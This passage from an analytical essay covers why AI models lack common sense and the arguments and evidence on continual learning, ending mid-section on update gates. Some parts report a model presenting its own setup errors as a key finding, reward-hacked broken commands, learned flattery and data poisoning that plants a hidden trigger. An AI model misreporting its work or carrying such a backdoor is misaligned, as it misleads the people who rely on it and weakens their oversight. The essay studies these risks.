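Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answers, and Lean checks proofs almost perfectly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. A wedding plan is harder to test, because nobody can check whether it worked until the wedding is over.

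A checker also makes mistakes cheap. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

When a model makes many attempts at a proof, a checker can pick out the one that works, and the failed attempts do no harm. A model that answers 500 everyday questions with an error rate of 1% will make about five mistakes, and without a checker all five reach the user. The first model seems brilliant and the second careless, although the second is right far more often. Claude may not have found its proof in this way, but the example shows why success at research doesn't imply reliability elsewhere.

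The choice of training tasks matters too. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025, Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, describes asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug. When told about it, the model apologises and brings back the first. Sutskever suspects that companies design their reinforcement learning tasks partly to help new models do well on particular tests.

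Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever both expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, only more so, and that they "generalize dramatically worse than people".

Sutskever accepts that evolution prepared people to learn vision and movement quickly. But people also learn mathematics and programming reliably, which their distant ancestors did not do, so he concludes that people may have a better way of learning than models do. Part of it could be what reinforcement learning researchers call a value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the final result. A learner driver can feel that a turn is going badly without waiting for an examiner, whereas a model in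 the simplest kind of reinforcement learning gets no signal until it has finished the task.

Sutskever says he has ideas about how to give machines this ability but won't discuss them in detail. His claim rests on observation and analogy, and his company has a stake in a different approach to training, so the claim is best treated as an informed hypothesis. A lack of automatic marking also can't explain every error. The tyre question has one right answer, so developers could easily train models on thousands of questions like it. They would then need to test whether the models had also improved at noticing other kinds of unstated fact.

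### Do the errors disappear?

This question is the main point of disagreement in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a September discussion. Patel asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason the world might not have superintelligence by 2036. Beren Millidge of Zyphra, who co-wrote the study of plasticity loss in language models, described a future in which AI becomes extremely good at whatever people put into a benchmark but keeps failing at other tasks. He thinks this is unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation in practice.

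John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines and another co-founder of OpenAI, described a recurring cycle in which a new model catches up with people in some areas and amazes its users, but starts to feel dumb after a month or so. Its weaker judgement and poor ability to check its own work then limit what people can do with it. He thinks the cycle may repeat more often than people expect.

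Many specific errors do disappear. In 2024 the best models scored about half the human average on SimpleBench, and the best models have since reached it. Chris Hay, an IBM scientist, says in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think it means* that the models that fail the car wash question are typically small or have their "thinking" switched off.

People fail trick questions too. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* describes a survey that asked 10,000 people whether to walk or drive to the car wash. Only 71.5% chose driving, which still beat 48 of the 53 models. Many of the people who chose walking probably answered without much thought, since the trained raters in *The Model Says Walk* got 96% of similar questions right. One silly answer is therefore poor evidence that a person or a model lacks common sense. But a person who walks to the car wash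 will discover the mistake on arrival, while a chatbot gets that feedback only if the user reports it.

### Without a body

Some researchers think this lack of consequences is the main problem. People learn how the world works by acting in it, whereas a language model mostly learns from other people's descriptions. A related idea is Moravec's paradox. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless although they are very complex. Abstract reasoning is much newer, and it feels hard because people aren't especially good at it.

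In September 2026, some tech workers in San Francisco connected chatbots to a Toyota Corolla, according to Slashdot's *Tech Workers Made ChatGPT Drive a Toyota Corolla* (2026). Four general-purpose models tried to steer it very slowly around cones in an empty car park, with a person behind the wheel for safety. Hi-News.ru's *Впервые нейросети посадили за руль настоящего автомобиля. Доехала только одна* (2026) reports that only GPT-6 Astra finished the course. One of the three that didn't finish was Claude Fable 5.1, which scores above the human average on SimpleBench.

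This fits Moravec's paradox, but Waymo's driverless cars show that machines can acquire a skill that evolved long ago, such as steering around obstacles, if engineers train them for it. The paradox doesn't explain the tyre error, which involves no seeing or moving. Sutskever's point about mathematics and programming suggests that people also have an advantage in skills that evolution had little time to refine.

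It is also unclear how much common sense depends on the senses. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research on blind people's beliefs about the usual colours of animals. Gaps in these beliefs are consistent with what sighted people leave unsaid, so reporting bias affects people too. But blind people have no general lack of common sense. They can still touch things, move around and find out what happens when they act, which may matter more than any single sense.

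### Learning to predict what happens next

A world model is a system that learns to predict how a scene will change, ideally including the effects of its own actions. It could learn from video much of what people never write down. Predicting every pixel of a video is wasteful, though, because most pixels depend on details such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. Yann LeCun therefore favours a joint-embedding approach. An encoder E turns each scene into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a predictor P estimates the embedding of a later scene from the current one and an action:

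loss = distance between P(E(current scene), action) and E(later scene)

The loss compares embeddings rather than pixels, so the encoder can leave out the leaves. But it could also produce the same embedding for every scene, which would reduce the loss to zero and make the model useless. Developers have to prevent this, for example by computing the target embeddings with a separate copy of the encoder that changes more slowly.

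A robot can use such a model to plan. Given a picture of the goal, such as a cup on a shelf, it uses the predictor to try out possible movements and chooses those that should bring the embedding closest to that of the goal. It then makes the first movement and looks again.

Meta released a model of this kind, V-JEPA 2, in June 2025, when LeCun was still its chief AI scientist. It learned from more than a million hours of video, then from about 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. It could then control arms in laboratories where it had never trained, picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. That success rate is still far too low for use in homes, but the result is good evidence that a machine can learn a lot about objects by watching and then need only a little data on actions.

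In principle, a world model could catch the tyre error by simulating the trip and finding that the car would not be there at the end. But V-JEPA 2 plans short robot arm movements, which is much simpler than planning an errand, and LeCun's broader design with Dupoux and Malik is still only a blueprint. Better predictions of how objects move may also do little to improve wedding plans, which depend more on how relatives get along.

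### Would continual learning supply common sense?

Continual learning would supply some of the missing knowledge. A lot of everyday knowledge is local, such as which cousins have quarrelled or which door in the office sticks, and pretraining can't include it. A model that kept learning could also get feedback on what happened when people took its advice.

But knowing a new fact isn't enough, as the frame problem shows. McCarthy and Hayes came across it while trying to represent actions in formal logic. A program that reasons this way needs statements of what each action changes and what it doesn't. Painting a chair, for example, changes its colour but not its position. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts, the program could need nearly 100,000 statements that a particular action doesn't affect a particular fact. Logicians later found compact ways to say that facts stay the same unless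 something changes them.

A broader version of the problem remains, which is how to decide what other beliefs to revise after one change. When a magazine ends its print edition, its editor should stop worrying about the printer's deadline and reconsider page references and the price of the back-cover advertisement, but she shouldn't change the spelling rules. She may be unsure whether to keep the crossword, which readers liked to fill in with a pen. She doesn't work this out by going through everything she believes about the magazine, and nobody could give her a complete list.

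A model that learns continually could make two opposite mistakes when it learns a new fact. It might store the fact but revise nothing else, like the small model that could recite a fact about Zorvathine but often couldn't apply it until it trained on varied examples. Or it might revise too much, which would look much like catastrophic forgetting.

Learning from corrections has a similar difficulty. If a user complains about the advice to walk to the tyre shop, the model could learn to check what has to be at the destination, or just to recommend driving. Both lessons fit the complaint, but the second gives the wrong answer when the next user lives across the street and wants to buy a gift card at the same shop. Current models already take account of requirements that don't apply, so there is a real risk that they will learn the cruder lesson. The bank agents in Tablan and colleagues' study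 had a related problem, since rules from earlier cases helped when the same case came back but not with new ones.

Continual learning would therefore give a model more of the experience from which people get their common sense, but how much it learned from that experience would depend on how well it generalised. If Sutskever is right that models generalise poorly, a model could remember thousands of corrections and still miss the next obvious thing. A model that generalised well might need only the complaint about the tyres to realise that a phone with a cracked screen also has to be taken to the repair shop.

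## Must AI learn as people do to do people's work?

An employer who wants a transcript tidied cares more about whether the worker can do it well enough than about whether the worker learned how through practice, from a manual or in pretraining. But Patel (2025) thinks that someone who never learns on the job couldn't do most office jobs well enough.

### Patel's case for learning on the job

Patel had spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools for his podcast. They tidied transcripts, picked clips to post online and helped him write essays. Short tasks with text in and text out should suit a language model perfectly, but he rated the models' work at five out of ten, and he had no way to help them improve. His argument of June 2025 runs roughly like this:

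- People are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise.
- Users can teach a released model only through written instructions.
- Written instructions can't replace practice.
- So current models can't work as employees, however well they do particular tasks.

The claim about instructions is based on Patel's comparison with learning the saxophone. A child learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting, and Patel thinks no notes on earlier students' mistakes, however refined, could replace this. He estimated that if AI progress had stopped that month, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared.

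The example works better for the saxophone than for editing, because a model can already write fluently and may only need to find out what a particular client wants. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also questioned in a comment on the essay whether people learn so differently from models. He thinks people mostly notice when something went well or badly and adjust a lot after a single case, which resembles reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but Greenblatt sees these as differences of degree, and both abilities are improving.

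Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, added an argument based on what AI companies buy. They pay other firms to build environments where models practice using a web browser or making financial models in Excel.

- If models could soon learn such skills on the job, it would be pointless to train them in beforehand.
- The companies spend heavily on training them in beforehand.
- So their own actions suggest that a human-like learner isn't near.

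One reply is that the companies only need these environments to create an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how machines can learn from experience. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. An AI researcher also wouldn't need the environments that teach PowerPoint. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an early test that supports his doubts. Agents tried to match a recent human invention they had never seen, a method for training a model on its own earlier mistakes. They ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing but achieved at most 15% of the method's gain. This was only one invention, and agents might do better on others.

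Another reply is that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for using a browser, but argues that most jobs also require skills specific to one company. He recalls a dinner where a biologist said she had to decide whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher answered that training a model for that would be easy. Patel objects that the laboratory would need one training pipeline for the way it prepares slides, another for its next small task, and so on, and that building them all would cost more than it saved.

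The macrophage example is a better argument than the spending on training. A firm that hires quick learners still prefers people who already know Excel, so companies might well pay for this training even if AI that learns as people do were close.

### Three replies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the practice environments differently in February 2026, in an interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. OpenAI's first GPT model, trained on a narrow range of text, generalised poorly. GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the web and could do things nobody had taught it, such as roughly continuing a list of house sizes and prices. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to go the same way as the range of practice tasks widens. On this account, the point of the Excel environment is to improve the model at many other things too. He argues:

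- Broad training gives a model general skills and far more knowledge than any one person has.
- A long context window lets it learn the particulars of a job, though somewhat less well than a person would.
- Together, these may be enough for most of the work that people expect from very advanced AI, without continual learning.

Amodei said he didn't know this for sure, and that Anthropic was also working on continual learning. His main evidence came from programming, where some of Anthropic's engineers no longer write any code and rarely complain that the model hasn't spent a year at the company. Patel objected that programmers have an unusual advantage, since the existing code serves as a written memory of the project. Amodei thought this supported his own view, because the model learns from its context what a new programmer might need six months to learn. For Patel's video editing, he imagined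 a model that studies past interviews, old edits and viewers' comments, and asks the staff questions.

Six months of experience would be a lot to fit into a context window. If an employee took in words at a reading pace of 250 a minute, 40 hours a week for 26 weeks, that would be:

1,040 hours × 60 minutes × 250 words = 15.6 million words

15.6 million ÷ 0.75 words per token ≈ 21 million tokens

That is ten to twenty times as large as the largest context windows that several companies now offer. People forget most of what they read and hear, so a model could manage with much less if it kept the right information, but choosing what to keep is hard, as it is with notes.

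The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in a reply to Patel that scaling up today's systems will produce something indistinguishable from continual learning. If that happens, an employer will have no reason to care that the weights stay fixed. But more context and computation may not be enough, so Lambert's view depends on much the same evidence as Amodei's.

Mowshowitz defends a more modest conclusion in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*:

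- Firms will reorganise work around what models do well, even if no model fits an existing job exactly.
- They have hardly begun to use better examples, tools and fine-tuning.
- So models stuck at the level of mid-2025 would still transform the economy.

He points out that employers often spend years training a person before it pays off, and hardly anyone has put that much effort into preparing a model for one role. He is also confident that, with enough attempts, he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. He may be right, but then the programmer would do most of the learning and, as in the macrophage example, somebody would have to pay for it again for the next instrument.

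Patel and Mowshowitz could both be right about the economy. Patel's estimate allows for the loss of a fifth of white-collar employment, and even that would transform the economy. Patel and Amodei disagree more directly about how much of an experienced worker's knowledge a model can get from its context, and how well training prepares it for tasks it wasn't trained on. Amodei attributes slow adoption to legal reviews, security checks and managers who have to approve the budget. Patel calls this kind of explanation "cope", since firms hire people all the time, and a model with human abilities would be easier to take on because it could read all of a company's messages in minutes.

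### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of new studies (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

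Epoch graded the results by the criteria it uses for human work, and a score of 100% meant it could safely hand over the task. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with averages of 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported averages for newer models of 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

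The models had one attempt per task, like new employees whose first drafts had to match the work of experienced colleagues, so these averages can't show how much learning would help. The individual failures are more informative.

In October, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean, simple one. This is good evidence for Patel's view, since having the examples in context wasn't enough for the model. A designer whose editor had called a few charts too crowded would probably start making simpler ones.

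GPT-6 Astra made a different kind of mistake in a pilot experiment. It set the tested models' output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Remembering a correction would prevent that exact error, but not a different flaw in the next experiment. Astra needed the habit of checking whether a surprising result came from its own setup, which is closer to common sense than to continual learning.

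The November models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That could seriously hinder learning on the job, because a worker who can't see that a colleague's version is better will learn little from comparing the two. A model that updated its weights using its own judgement might even get worse. Greenblatt's point about self-checking applies here, and storing more experience would not fix this poor judgement.

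Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. A better model made this possible without learning on the job, as Amodei would expect.

### Long projects, games and paid work

Amodei's view implies that a model should do well when everything it needs to know is written down. The AA-Briefcase benchmark comes close to testing this. Its projects would take several weeks and come with thousands of source files, including emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model at the time, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria.

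The 3% figure makes the work look worse than it was. If a task had 20 independent criteria and a model met each one 84% of the time, it would meet all 20 on about 3% of tasks (0.84²⁰ ≈ 0.03). But the low scores on a third of the tasks are harder to dismiss. Access to the written record evidently wasn't enough for Fable 5, though we can't tell from the benchmark whether months of experience would have helped it more than better reasoning would have.

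A test with the card game Earthborne Rangers is closer to Patel's saxophone lesson. Epoch AI first had agents play ten times and take their own notes. In another version, it gave them detailed information about the game and all the advice an experienced player could think of. The advice helped them achieve only 2 to 3.5 more of the game's 21 objectives, leaving them far below expert players, who achieve about 20. So very good instructions didn't make up for a lack of skill, and practice helped these agents even less, at least when they could learn from it only through notes.

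New models have improved much faster than that at another card game, Slay the Spire. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, the leading models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, the best model wins 20% of games and top players win an estimated 85%. Models have less information about the game's sequel, which came out in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with about 95% for top players. General ability can therefore help a model play an unfamiliar game fairly well, but people with a lot of practice still play much better.

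In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz quotes a report from Andon Labs, which made the benchmark, that Fable 5.2 did poorly and struggled with memory. Memory was only part of the problem, because Fable 5.2 also paid 40% more for its stock and treated customer complaints and failing suppliers as possible tests of its character.

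The evidence from paid work is more favourable to Amodei. The Remote Labor Index has 240 freelance projects, worth $600 each on average, in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether an agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. The best success rate rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in under eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Mowshowitz describes a further large gain with Fable 5.2. Agents made these gains without having to remember a client from one project to the next.

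However, freelance projects come with a brief and end on delivery, so they suit a worker with no history at the firm. The same limitation applies to a study by Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026), in which workers rated AI performance on over 3,000 text-based tasks from their own occupations. The more than 17,000 ratings showed broad and steady improvement, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few areas. But an editor could rate a model highly for tidying a paragraph and still not trust it to run the magazine. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" a general intelligence, but uses a definition that leaves out most jobs, because using a computer is only part of them.

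Better models can make up for a lack of learning if they arrive often enough. In a pilot experiment reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave people eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning program with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. Few employees become 1.8 times as fast within months, even with practice. But everyone did the same one-day task, so nobody needed to know a firm's history. Progress on messier work may be slower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the length of task OpenAI's models reliably complete inside the company grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark projections had suggested.

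### Is know-how the same gap under another name?

In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, described the remaining gaps as know-how, plumbing and experimentation. If plumbing means connecting a model to the right files, accounts and software, it is a separate problem from learning, because even a brilliant new employee can't do much without that access.

Know-how overlaps a good deal with what Patel says is missing, but some of it is general. Most accountants know how to chase a missing receipt, and a developer can collect examples and train every copy of a model on them. Other know-how belongs to one workplace, such as what a doubtful macrophage looks like on a particular laboratory's slides or which jokes a particular magazine's readers enjoy. Nobody outside that workplace can supply it in advance, and it changes. People mostly get it by trying things and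 seeing what happens, so experimentation may be more a way to close this gap than a separate gap.

It matters who does the experimenting. A firm's staff could try out ways of using a model and write down what works, so that the model would never have to learn anything itself. This could be enough for stable procedures, but judging by the card-game guide, it will sometimes fail even when an expert writes the advice. The firm would also still be paying people to do the learning. To find out how much of its know-how is local, a firm could give a model all its files and accounts, then compare its work with a new employee's after one week and again after six months. If the employee had pulled further ahead by then, better access to the firm's files and systems would be unlikely to close the gap.

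## What would a solution have to achieve?

The employee in that comparison could pull ahead because the model needs too many corrections, forgets the early ones or doesn't recognize when they apply. It would therefore be better to test for each of these failures separately when checking whether continual learning is solved.

### Six requirements and a test for each

Suppose a magazine tries out a model and a newly hired editor for six months and gives both the same feedback. It could measure six things:

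| Requirement | Measurement | Reasonable standard |
|---|---|---|
| Learn from few examples | Corrections needed before a kind of mistake stops | As few as the new editor needs |
| Keep old skills | Fall from the best earlier score on each old task | No larger than the editor's |
| Use lessons in new situations | How often it applies an unmentioned lesson where it matters, minus how often it does so where it doesn't | As high as the editor's |
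| Discard what is out of date | Share of work that follows a changed rule, and share that still follows the unchanged ones | Both as high as the editor's |
| Judge its own work | How often it picks the better of two drafts when one is its own | As often as an experienced editor |
| Affordable cost | Monthly cost of training, storage, use and testing | Less than the improvement is worth |

One system has to meet all six standards over the same six months, because some are trivial to meet alone. For example, a model that never changes keeps all its old skills. Notes, new weights or frequent new versions would all be acceptable methods.

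For the third test, the magazine could announce that it has ended its print edition, then include "see page 12" in two later articles. The model should delete the phrase from the article where it refers to the magazine, but keep it in the other, a review, where it refers to a printed book. Deleting both would show that the model had applied the change too broadly.

Fallah and colleagues measure retention as the drop from the best score their system reached on each group of tasks after training on that group. Their best method of updating the weights lost 4.2 points, while putting earlier examples in the prompt lost 8.9. The first test also needs a comparison with the same model without its experience, as in Continual Learning Bench.

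### Is the gap only a matter of degree?

Greenblatt sees only a difference of degree between models and people on two of the requirements, judging one's own work and learning from few examples. He also thinks an automated training loop with simple fine-tuning and some reinforcement learning could probably handle Patel's podcast tasks, but that nobody had turned this into an easy product.

The judgement has to remain reliable while the model is being trained to satisfy it, which is difficult. Suppose 10% of a model's drafts are good, and it approves all of these but also 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, it approves 100 good ones and 45 bad ones, so almost a third of the drafts it learns from are bad. Training then makes similar bad drafts more common, much as Composer learned to issue broken commands because its rewards didn't penalise them.

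Greenblatt also compares the computation involved. He puts a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, which would be 3 × 10¹⁴ a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years. In June 2025 he expected training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon:

10²⁷ ÷ (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300

One such run would use enough computation for about 3,300 lifetimes of learning. The largest run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for about 1,700 lifetimes. Companies may have used more for newer models without publishing the figure.

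A model that learned as much from each example as a person does, using as little computation as a brain, should become vastly superhuman after a training run of this size. So a model that had only just caught up with people at work would still be learning less from each example than a person does, or using more computation on it than a brain does.

If a model needed 1,000 times as much computation as a brain for each example, a run of 10²⁷ operations would cover only about three lifetimes. The same would be true if Greenblatt's figure for the brain were 1,000 times too low, which is possible because nobody knows exactly how to count a brain's operations. Greenblatt accepts that progress might then be less sudden.

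Computation can sometimes substitute for experience. Patel gives the example of EfficientZero in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. After two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, the program would probably beat a human novice, but it plays dozens of simulated games for each step in the real one. An editing model would have to simulate readers, which is much harder than simulating a game.

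Patel's later essay, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, challenges the idea that the gap is only one of degree. Larger models learn more from each example, so a large enough one might seem able to match people. Patel's objection uses a standard formula for a language model's loss:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Because weights and data have separate terms, even an infinitely large model removes only the middle one. In the Chinchilla study, DeepMind's 2022 work on this formula, α is about 0.34 and β about 0.28. With the best balance of size and data, the data term is then about 55% of the loss above E. Removing the middle term would let the data term grow by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.82 without raising the total, so the model could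 manage with less data by a factor of:

1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

That is far too little, since Llama 3 was trained on at least 134,000 times as much language as a twelve-year-old has heard. Patel adds that an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language, while models need large amounts of expert data for each new skill even after pretraining.

This is a strong argument against relying on size alone. It doesn't refute Greenblatt, who also expects training methods to improve. A different method could change the formula's constants or replace the formula. Even if the difference is one of degree, it can be large enough to need a new idea.

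### The cost of weights for every user

To learn each user's preferences in its weights, a model would need some separate weights for each user. Full copies would be far too expensive. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a million copies would need 64,000 terabytes. LoRA reduces this enormously. Mind Lab (2026), in *On the Scaling of PEFT*, gives an example of an adapter for a model of this size that has only 70 million weights:

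70 million × 2 bytes = 140 megabytes per user

140 megabytes × 1 million users = 140 terabytes

Seven 20-terabyte hard drives would hold all of them, not counting backups. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes a system with larger adapters, of 2 gigabytes each, which would raise the total to 2,000 terabytes. Even so, storage isn't the main obstacle.

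Using the adapters costs more. Chips are most efficient when they apply the same weights to many people's requests in a single multiplication. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains that requests with different adapters can still share the multiplication by the original weights, but each adapter needs its own multiplication.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRazor*, measured the resulting delay with 256 requests at a time. When they increased the number of different adapters from 8 to 128, the time for each step, which adds one token to every answer, rose from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds in a model with 3 billion weights. The number of tokens produced per second fell by more than half:

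8 adapters: 256 ÷ 0.0219 ≈ 11,700 tokens a second

128 adapters: 256 ÷ 0.0488 ≈ 5,200 tokens a second

A model with 7 billion weights slowed down by almost the same factor. Some of the delay came from software that wastefully reserved enough capacity for each adapter to handle all 256 requests, even if it was serving only two. Fixing this cut the time spent on 128 adapters by about 28%.

Li and colleagues also tried switching an adapter off partway through an answer. With both changes, the system handled up to three times as many requests, with an average relative fall in accuracy of 2.9%. When the smaller model skipped 92% of the adapter's work, its accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points on medical questions, but it fell more on mathematics. Switching off early might not suit an editor's adapter, because a lesson about the word "utilise" is useless if the adapter is switched off before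 the word comes up.

An operator also has to keep track of the adapters and load the right one when a user returns. *MinT* (2026), which describes Mind Lab's system for this, reports a test with a catalogue of a million adapter versions for one shared model. Personal weights therefore seem technically feasible. If they roughly double the cost of running a model, a magazine that pays an editor's salary could easily afford them, but the provider of a free chatbot might not be able to.

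### Pooling what many copies learn

If each adapter serves only one user, nobody else benefits from what it learns. Patel thinks pooling lessons could be one of AI's greatest advantages, because copies of one model could work in every kind of job and combine what they learned. In his later essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he imagines a model that works with someone for a week and gets a thumbs up or down. If the week went well, self-distillation or a similar method would add the lessons to the shared weights.

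Combining the lessons is harder than collecting them. Suppose 1,000 copies each work for a different firm, and one discovers a better way to check invoices. Averaging all the adapters would shrink that copy's contribution to a thousandth. If half of the firms use British spelling and half American, the two lessons would cancel out. The system would have to distinguish lessons that are useful everywhere from those useful to only one firm, which takes some of the same judgement as deciding when a lesson applies.

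Mind Lab also tried keeping the adapters separate and combining their answers by vote. On a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 36.4% with one adapter to 48.7% with 198. But voting with 198 adapters takes about 198 times as much computation per problem as using one, and it works only when answers can match exactly, which rewritten paragraphs almost never do.

Pooling could also expose private information. A system could learn from one conversation that page references need checking when a magazine goes online, and that a particular magazine will end its print edition next month. The first is harmless to share, but the second may be secret. A personal adapter keeps both from other users, and the operator can delete it when the customer leaves.

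Deleting something from shared weights is less reliable. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, cite research in which further training on related material restored knowledge that developers had supposedly removed from models. Developers can limit any one user's influence by adding random noise to the updates, a technique called differential privacy, but the noise tends to drown out rare lessons, such as the better way to check invoices.

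### Why old safety tests may stop applying

In February 2026, the columnist Ross Douthat asked Amodei how fixed an AI system's alignment with human values would be when millions of agents were learning more continuously. Amodei replied that the problem has been easier because current agents have fixed weights, so although they meet an enormous variety of situations, "it's like it's the same person" in all of them. He said learning on the job would introduce new alignment problems. He doubts that AI necessarily needs continual learning, so he suggested that one way to make AI safe might be to do without it, perhaps under an international treaty. He was sceptical about such a treaty but thought the idea wasn't hopeless.

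Tests before release apply to one set of weights, but a model that keeps learning may gradually move away from what the developer tested, even if every user means well. For example, users who reward agreeable answers could teach it to flatter them. Chen and colleagues point out that the usual alignment methods assume a single round of training, and that repeating the whole process for every correction is impractical.

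More thorough testing before release can't fully solve this. Bakman and colleagues proved that no test based only on a model's answers can guarantee that the model will stay aligned after even one harmless-looking update. Two networks can give identical answers but respond differently to training. Suppose one network multiplies its input by 1 and then by 1 again, while another multiplies it by 10 and then by 0.1. Both return the input unchanged. But the same small step of gradient descent changes the second network's output about 50 times as much, because the size of the change depends on the sum of the squared weights (100.01 against 2). The researchers confirmed the result using language models they had deliberately built to be fragile, so their experiments don't show how often this happens by accident.

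Checking the new training data has limits too. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data can have little or no effect alone but teach a model a hidden behaviour when mixed with similar, clean data. The contrast with the clean examples helps the model link the behaviour to a particular cue. In one harmless version, the model learned to answer in German when a certain name appeared.

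An operator who checked each user's data separately could therefore approve data that causes problems when combined for training. Clarke and colleagues mostly tested two small language models with data they had made themselves, so the risk for large models is uncertain. But their result is a good reason to test the updated model as well as the data.

### Updating a model without changing the certified file

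Every update complicates certification, because safety reports and approvals refer to one exact model file. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026, *In-Cell Learning*) found a way to teach a model new facts without changing that file.

The method applies to models in a compressed format that rounds each weight to one of 16 levels. Suppose three neighbouring levels are 0, 0.1 and 0.2. A stored value of 0.1 then represents any weight between 0.05 and 0.15. Training may move the weight only within this interval:

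weight in use = stored weight + room × tanh(z)

The room is the distance to the nearest edge of the interval, here 0.05 (the real method leaves a small margin). Training changes z, and tanh(z) always lies between −1 and 1, so the weight can't cross the edge. If tanh(z) is 0.6, the weight in use is 0.13, which still rounds to 0.1. The update goes into a separate file, which is 0.1 to 0.4 gigabytes for a model with 27 billion weights. Removing the file restores the certified model exactly.

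Liu and colleagues taught several published models between 83% and 99% of a set of real facts in this way. Replay again greatly improved retention. With replay, one model retained 84.8% of what it had learned from its first task after five later updates, compared with 19.3% without it.

But the updated model still behaves differently from the certified one, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that the old test results apply to it. Over one series of updates, the score on HellaSwag, the common-sense test of choosing sensible endings, fell by 13.7 points. So the method can reliably restore the tested model, but it doesn't show that the updated one is safe.

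The room for new learning also runs out. Liu and colleagues estimate that in the smaller models, one file could absorb only 2.3 to 3.4 times as much as it learned from its first task. The operator must then round the weights again, which produces a new file that needs its own certification. When an 8-billion-weight model was taught six tasks in a row, this repeated rounding, together with replay, preserved at least 92.8% of what each earlier task had taught. But over one run, the model's score on newly taught tasks fell from 0.761 to 0.376, so it was losing plasticity.

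### Gates, rollback and repeated tests

A gate tests each proposed update and decides whether to accept it. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* gives a simple condition for when this leads to improvement on average:

p × a × G > (1 − p) × b × L

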